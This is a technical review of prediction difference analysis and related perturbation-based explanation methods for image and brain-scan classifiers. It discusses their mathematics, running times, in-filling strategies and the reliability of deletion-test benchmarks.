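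A map of the parachute score, again relative to the average, would distinguish these cases, because the basket should be blue if it counts against "parachute". The result would still apply to only one photograph. To test what the network has learned in general, one could replace baskets with people in many balloon photographs and do the reverse in parachute photographs.

AlexNet's map of the same balloon gives more importance to the sky, which Zintgraf and colleagues tentatively attribute to its simpler architecture. Two photographs are too few to test this explanation, especially as the three networks differ in many other ways. Some of the sky's score could also come from the replacement pixels, if AlexNet reacts to small differences between real and sampled sky.

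In a 2016 workshop paper by Zintgraf and colleagues, AlexNet was almost certain that a photograph showed a golf ball, yet large parts of the map were blue. They suggested that two intense red spots on the ball, perhaps caused by its surface texture, outweighed the evidence for "rugby ball". But PDA scores don't add up to the prediction, so comparing the amounts of red and blue can't show that one outweighed the other. The scale of the scores may explain the blue areas better. If hiding a patch raises the probability from 0.999 to 0.9995, the patch scores −1 bit, although the prediction has hardly changed.

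### Brain scans

The medical demonstration used MRI scans of 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people in Amsterdam. The scans measured fractional anisotropy, the degree to which water in the tissue diffuses in one direction. Damage to the brain's white matter tends to lower it. Zintgraf and colleagues used only 70 of the patients, to balance the classes, and trained a classifier on 12 slices of each scan. In 10-fold cross-validation, which tests each tenth of the data on a classifier trained on the rest, accuracy was 69.3%, or 97 of 140 people, compared with 70 expected from guessing.

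To explain the classifier's decisions about brain scans, the researchers hid cubes of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each inside a larger cube of 7 × 7 × 7 voxels (k = 3, l = 7). They compared the resulting prediction difference analysis (PDA) maps with a plot of the classifier's weights, a common method in neuroscience. The PDA maps looked less noisy and scattered than the weights, and they were specific to each scan, whereas the weights were the same for every patient.

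The classifier was a logistic regression, which is a linear model and not a deep network. The demonstration therefore gives no evidence about deep networks, but it does make it possible to work out what the maps should look like. The log-odds of HIV are a weighted sum of the voxels:

ln odds(HIV | x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ

For a linear function, averaging the output over many samples gives the same result as applying the function to the average sample, a property that Chen, Janizek and colleagues use in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). PDA averages probabilities instead of log-odds, but the two give nearly the same answer when the samples change the log-odds only slightly. That is likely here, since each cube contains at most 27 of about 119,000 voxels. The score of a cube C is then approximately

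WE(C) ≈ (1 / ln 2) · Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ)

where the sum runs over the voxels in the cube, mⱼ is the value that the surrounding voxels predict for voxel j, and dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits.

Suppose a voxel has a weight of −2 and its surroundings predict a value of 0.45. If a patient's actual value is 0.35, the voxel contributes −2 × −0.10 = 0.2 to the log-odds, or 0.29 bits of evidence for HIV. If another patient's value is 0.50, the same voxel contributes 0.14 bits against HIV. The weight is the same for both patients, so their maps differ only because their voxel values depart from the predicted values by different amounts.

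Averaging over overlapping cubes also spreads each voxel's contribution over its neighbours, which would make almost any map look less scattered. A fairer comparison would have multiplied each weight by the difference between the patient's value at that voxel and the average over all participants, then smoothed the result in the same way. That map would also be specific to each patient and would need no sampling.

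Zintgraf and colleagues saw distinct patterns in the maps of four healthy people and four HIV patients, but each map shows the evidence for that person's own class. With two classes, switching from "HIV" to "healthy" reverses every sign, so the same departure at the same voxel would be red in one group and blue in the other. This reversal may account for some of the visible difference between the groups.

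Conditional sampling could also hide part of the disease. According to the review *Bridging brain and blood*, white matter damage from HIV can begin in the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, and later spread over wide areas. If fractional anisotropy is evenly low across a whole region, the values sampled for a cube based on the voxels around it will also be low. They then differ little from the actual values, so the region scores low even if the classifier gives it large weights.

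PDA also does not remove the main objection to plotting weights, which is that a feature can have a large weight without being related to the disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features. The first is the class signal z, which is 1 or −1, plus noise. The second is the same noise without the signal. The weights 1 and −1 cancel the noise and recover z exactly, although the second feature alone contains no information about the class.

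Suppose the noise in this model is also 1 or −1 with equal probability. When z is 1 and the noise is −1, the features are 0 and −1, and the output is 1. Hiding either feature lowers the average output to 0, so conditional PDA gives both a score of 1. These scores correctly describe the classifier, which does use the second feature, but they would mislead a doctor who took the map as a picture of the disease.

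### Judging maps by eye

Zintgraf and colleagues chose the main photographs from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and describe them as quite representative. An appendix shows PDA maps for 34 randomly chosen ImageNet images beside gradient saliency maps. These help readers judge whether the main examples are typical, but not whether any of the maps are correct. The paper has no numerical score for map quality, no user study, and no images whose correct explanation is known. Zintgraf and colleagues claim no medical validity for the MRI results, and a thorough assessment with medical experts was outside their scope.

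A map can look convincing and still be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gradually replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output end. The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps from two of the gradient methods they tested, but the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the layers nearest the output. They did not test PDA, but their result is a reason not to trust its red and blue areas just because the shapes look right.

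Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that some of these conclusions may be due to the tasks Adebayo and colleagues chose rather than to the saliency methods. But they agree that evaluating maps beyond informal inspection remains a fundamental challenge.

The problem persists in medical imaging. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared several attribution methods, not including PDA, on a breast MRI classifier. In a malignant example, all the maps made for a specific class highlighted the lesion. The researchers then removed image patches in order of importance and measured the classifier's average confidence during the removal, which should be low if a map correctly identifies the patches that matter. Across the test set, the averages for these methods ranged from 0.336 to 0.447, compared with 0.512 when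 patches were removed in random order. Two methods tied for the best result, although their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different.

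## What measured tests found

The first measured test of the method used problems with known correct explanations, which tests on photographs lack. In their 2008 paper, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko created five artificial problems, each with 1,000 training and 1,000 test instances, and trained five kinds of classifier on each problem. Because they had written the rules that set the class, they could work out what score each feature should get. They then measured the Euclidean distance between those scores and the method's scores, with 0 meaning perfect agreement.

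One of the problems was parity, where the class depends on whether the number of 1s among the relevant features is odd or even. The distance was 0.01 for a decision tree and 0.39 for naive Bayes. Most of that gap comes from the classifiers. A decision tree can learn parity, but naive Bayes weighs each feature separately, and no single feature helps predict the class in a parity problem. Its predictions are close to guesses, so even a correct explanation of them won't match the parity rule. The distance is a reliable test of the explanation only when the classifier has learned the problem.

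Parity also suits the method, because changing any relevant feature flips the class. An OR problem would have been harder. Nobody can write down the rule for "tabby cat", and even a correct rule would describe cats rather than the network, which might be relying on other objects in the image, such as a sofa. The 2008 method also treated features as independent, so the test did not evaluate conditional sampling.

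### One fill instead of ten samples

Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, criticized the 2017 version on four grounds. It is slow, and ten samples give only a rough average. A normal distribution is a poor model of natural images. A model that uses only the pixels around a patch also ignores the rest of the scene, which can change what the patch means.

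Their own version fixes the first two. It keeps the normal distribution but draws no samples from it. Instead it fills the patch once with the conditional mean, the values that the surrounding pixels predict, and runs the network once. The justification moves the averaging from the network's output back to its input:

1. PDA takes the ordinary average of the probabilities from many filled images. Zhou and Kainz replace this with a normalized geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities, takes the root, and rescales the results to add up to 1 across the classes. For a softmax, this equals averaging the raw scores and applying the softmax once.
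2. Convolutions and other linear layers let an average pass through exactly.
3. Rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero, let it pass through approximately. If the input is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation σ, the error is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. It nearly vanishes when the mean is far from 0 compared with σ.
4. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of k values, also works approximately when the inputs vary little.

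Zhou and Kainz derive a bound of log k + σ²/2 for the fourth step, where σ is the largest standard deviation among the inputs. This bound stays above zero even when the inputs don't vary, so it can't show that the error is small. A better choice of constant in the same derivation gives σ√(2 ln k), which falls to zero as σ does.

The first step can also go wrong. If the original prediction is 0.99 and two samples give 0.99 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.745, which gives a score of 5.08 bits. The normalized geometric mean is 0.909, which gives 3.31 bits. The two scores agree closely only when the samples give similar predictions.

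Zhou and Kainz measured the error on AlexNet by comparing the single fill with the average of 500 samples, using 200 random images and one fixed patch location. For more than half of the images, the difference in probability was very close to zero, and larger errors were increasingly rare. The result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because a fixed patch often covers something unimportant, where any reasonable fill leaves the prediction unchanged. Zhou and Kainz expected larger errors in deeper networks such as VGG-16, because each layer adds some error.

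The speed-up was about tenfold, as expected from replacing ten runs with one. The maps also looked less noisy. In a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, the original method gave its highest scores to part of a wall. The single-fill map did not, but the high scores on the wall returned when Zhou and Kainz filled each patch with the average of ten samples instead of the exact mean. Those scores therefore probably came from random variation in the samples. This seems to conflict with the finding of Zintgraf and colleagues that using more than ten samples made no significant difference, though neither group tested many images.

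If the approximation holds, PDA with a normal distribution is close to occlusion with a smooth local fill. The conditional mean of a 10 × 10 patch smoothly continues the patch's border, and using that single fill gives nearly the same result as averaging over all the samples. This is still better than a grey square, which adds a hard edge to the image. But "averaging over everything the patch could have contained" overstates what the 2017 implementation does.

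Zhou and Kainz also tried a version that needs even less computation, just one forward and one backward pass. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between the pixel's actual and predicted values. The same formula, with weights in place of gradients, approximates PDA for the linear brain-scan classifier. On VGG-16, the maps were too noisy to be of much use.

### Contextual PDA

In *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, Gu and Tresp (2019) examined saturation. They removed one zebra's head or part of a body from a photograph of two zebras and recorded the probability that five networks assigned to "zebra". AlexNet and Inception-v3 stayed at 0.9999 throughout. Without the head, VGG-16 fell from 0.9999 to 0.9995 and DenseNet from 0.9805 to 0.9711. Removing parts of the body raised DenseNet's probability, to 0.9900 in one case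 and 0.9873 in the other.

Gu and Tresp clipped these regions out or replaced them with noise instead of using conditional samples, so the figures are not PDA scores. PDA hides much smaller areas and fills them with something closer to the original, so it would probably have produced even smaller changes.

The choice of measure matters more here. Gu and Tresp used the difference in probability, which is a negligible 0.0004 for VGG-16. But the odds fall from 9,999 to 1,999, so the head scores about 2.3 bits in weight of evidence, the same change in log-odds as a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.64.

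Calibration, the remedy Blücher and colleagues prefer, multiplies all the raw scores by a constant. This could make VGG-16's fall visible in plain probabilities too, but it is unlikely to turn DenseNet's rise into a fall. When Gu and Tresp repeated the test on the raw scores, they still found saturation in some networks, including Inception-v3 and ResNet.

Their alternative, Contextual PDA, turns the question round and asks how well the classifier does with one patch and nothing else. Let f(x) be the prediction for the whole image and f(xᵢ) the prediction for patch i alone. The difference f(x) − f(xᵢ) measures what all the other patches contribute, and the method divides it equally among them. With n patches, the score of patch i is

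rᵢ = Σ [f(x) − f(xⱼ)] / (n − 1)

where the sum runs over every patch j except i. Since a patch's score leaves out only its own term, the ranking is simply the ranking of f(xᵢ). The patches that score highest are the ones the classifier recognizes best in isolation.

Contextual PDA fixes the OR case but introduces a failure on parity, where one feature alone gives no information and all features, relevant or not, get the same score.

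For photographs, Gu and Tresp cut out a 20 × 20 patch, enlarge it to the network's full input size, and classify it. This avoids having to fill in removed pixels, but the network must classify a magnified fragment, such as a zebra's stripes enlarged elevenfold. They acknowledge that the method needs a classifier that handles changes in scale and position well.

One test compared contextual PDA with PDA and LIME on 1,000 validation images, using VGG-16. It measured how far the log-odds fell when a 9 × 9 square of a constant mean colour covered the highest-scoring position in each map. Contextual PDA did better than both other methods, although the results appear only as a bar chart. An occlusion map made with the same square has its maximum where that square lowers the log-odds most, so no other map can beat it on this test. A good result therefore means that a method agrees with occlusion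 about the single most sensitive spot, which covers 0.16% of the image.

### Running times

This table gives the minutes that PDA needed to explain one image:

| Network | Zintgraf and colleagues | Zhou and Kainz, network runs only | Gu and Tresp |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| GoogLeNet | 30 | 33 | not tested |
| VGG-16 | 70 | 172 | 87 |

The figures from Zhou and Kainz are calculated from their time per batch of 160 images and exclude about five minutes of sampling. They are also based on one patch position per pixel, which overstates the number of runs by about 9%. Both later teams used a Tesla K80 graphics card, but their times for VGG-16 differ by a factor of two, so the software must matter a good deal. Gu and Tresp needed over six hours to produce a single AlexNet map on an ordinary processor.

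Contextual PDA was about 120 times faster than PDA on VGG-16, taking 42.68 seconds instead of 86.62 minutes. Most of the speedup comes from settings that PDA could also use. Gu and Tresp moved their patch five pixels at a time, which cuts the number of positions by a factor of 25. With the same step, PDA would take about three and a half minutes. Adding the single fill of Zhou and Kainz would reduce that to about 20 seconds.

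### Stronger in-filling

Two later papers tested in-filling with the stronger generative models that Zintgraf and colleagues had expected to help, but neither measured PDA itself.

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduced FIDO, which searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the classifier confident while a generative network fills in the rest. Chang and colleagues ran it with six kinds of fill on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a ResNet classifier. They used two measures, and lower is better for both. The saliency metric crops the image to the highlighted region, enlarges the crop, and gives better scores to small crops that the classifier still recognizes. The other measure is the share of images in which a box around the highlighted pixels misses the object.

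| Fill used by FIDO | Saliency metric | Localization error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of surrounding pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Generative adversarial network | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The strongest model scored best on the saliency metric and worst on localization. Chang and colleagues put little weight on the localization result, because a compact region that is enough for the classifier need not fill a box drawn around the whole animal. That is fair, especially since a fixed box in the centre of the image had an error of 46.9%, lower than nearly every version.

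Filling with the average of surrounding pixels resembles the smooth fill that PDA gets from a normal distribution. It achieved about a third of the best model's improvement over mean colour in the saliency metric. The comparison is loose because FIDO fills large areas and PDA only small patches, but it suggests that PDA's fill was better than mean colour and that much better fills were possible.

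Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, first tested how well different fills remove an object. They replaced the birds in 1,000 photographs with each fill and measured how often an Inception-v3 network still identified the right species. It was correct for 26.4% of the images with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated background and 4.4% with noise. Grey fill left the bird's outline visible. Noise removed the bird most effectively but left an unnatural picture.

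They then put the generative network into three existing methods, including plain occlusion with a 29 × 29 square. Occlusion with a generated fill is the closest either paper comes to PDA with a strong conditional model, although it uses one fill per position instead of averaging over several. On 2,000 ImageNet images, the new fill lowered occlusion's localization error from 41.9% to 38.95%, hardly better than the 39.7% from drawing a box around the whole image. A separate measurement on 1,000 images explains the gain. When a 53 × 53 square lay entirely outside the object's box, the probability of the class changed by 0.09 on average with a grey fill and by 0.04 with a generated one, so more than half of the grey square's effect there came from the square itself and not from the content it hid.

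### How deletion tests can favour a method

Agarwal and Nguyen also ran a deletion test, as Poolpol and colleagues did with breast scans. The test removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the classifier's confidence. The removed pixels have to be replaced with something, so the test requires a choice of fill, just as the methods being tested do. A method that searched for the regions where grey fill lowers confidence the most has an advantage when the test also uses grey.

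Chang and colleagues tested maps on 1,533 images by replacing pixels with content from their strongest generative model. The version of FIDO built on that same model needed the fewest pixels to lower the classifier's score, but they concede that it may be better adapted to the test. The versions that used the autoencoder or the local average also beat the cruder fills, even though they didn't use the test's model.

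The deletion test of Agarwal and Nguyen is more convincing because it set pixels to zero, as plain occlusion does, which should have favored plain occlusion. Occlusion with generated content still did better on ImageNet, with an average confidence of 0.177 compared with 0.200 for plain occlusion (lower is better). Random maps scored 0.208, so plain occlusion was barely better than chance. On Places365, a collection of scenes, plain occlusion scored 0.256, worse than the 0.215 for random maps, while occlusion with generated content scored 0.194.

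Later work showed that the ranking of explanation methods can depend on what replaces the removed regions. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked gradient saliency, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which all use the network's internals. When the most important regions were removed first, integrated gradients came first if patches from training photographs filled the gaps and last if a diffusion model did. When the least important regions were removed first, it came last with the patches and first with the diffusion model.

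One study also measured how much confidence in the original class a classifier keeps when random regions of an image are removed. Changing what filled the removed regions moved this figure by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. To reduce the fill's influence, the study runs the test in both directions and scores the gap between the two curves. A harsh fill lowers both curves, so its effect largely cancels. With this scoring, the rankings agreed across 40 ways of removing regions. Such a safeguard matters because *From Flexibility to Manipulation* reports that innocent-looking changes in a test's settings can greatly change which explanation method looks best.

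### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The 2018 and 2019 results are in one sense dated, because they rely on networks from 2012 to 2016 and on generative models far behind current ones. Recent tests use better fills but have new problems.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a deletion test that uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to replace the top 10% to 50% of pixels with content from the classifier's second most likely class. When more than 50% are replaced, Stable Diffusion often just adds a new object of that class. The images look natural, but the test measures the effect of adding evidence for that class rather than the effect of treating the region as unknown.

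In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) gave LIME a newer in-filling network, LaMa. To measure realism, they calculated the distance between the features that an Inception-v3 network extracts from 10,000 real images and from 50,000 altered versions. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for LIME's usual mean colours, and 56.5 for DeepFill, the family of models that Agarwal and Nguyen had used. If DeepFill's images are less realistic than flat patches of colour, realism may not explain the earlier gains. However, LIME hides many regions at once, which are harder to fill in than a single square.

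The distance could also be low because the model puts the removed object back, since the real images in the comparison were the originals of the altered ones. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips in a photograph, LaMa rebuilt them from slivers left at the edge of the mask. Widening the mask by a few pixels removed the rose hips, and in similar examples an eight-pixel margin made the classifier's confidence drop sharply. On 100 ImageNet images, they report better explanations than those from LIME with either older fill, but they compared only versions of LIME and used a classifier from 2015.

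The rose hips show a stronger form of the predictable-pixel problem. PDA's normal distribution could not have reconstructed them, but a better conditional model can. As the model improves, it restores more of the evidence and the scores fall. PDA with a modern model would therefore need larger patches or wider margins as well as a new fill.

PDA's standard settings require 462,250 fills for one map. At the 0.2 seconds per image that Agarwal and Nguyen measured for DeepFill, that would take more than 25 hours. Their coarser grid of 66 × 66 positions, with one fill at each, would reduce this to 4,356 fills and about 15 minutes. Lindl and colleagues decided against diffusion models because they were too slow for the roughly 1,000 altered images that LIME needs per explanation. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) does use Stable Diffusion,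 but for the narrower task of removing objects or backgrounds from drone photographs.
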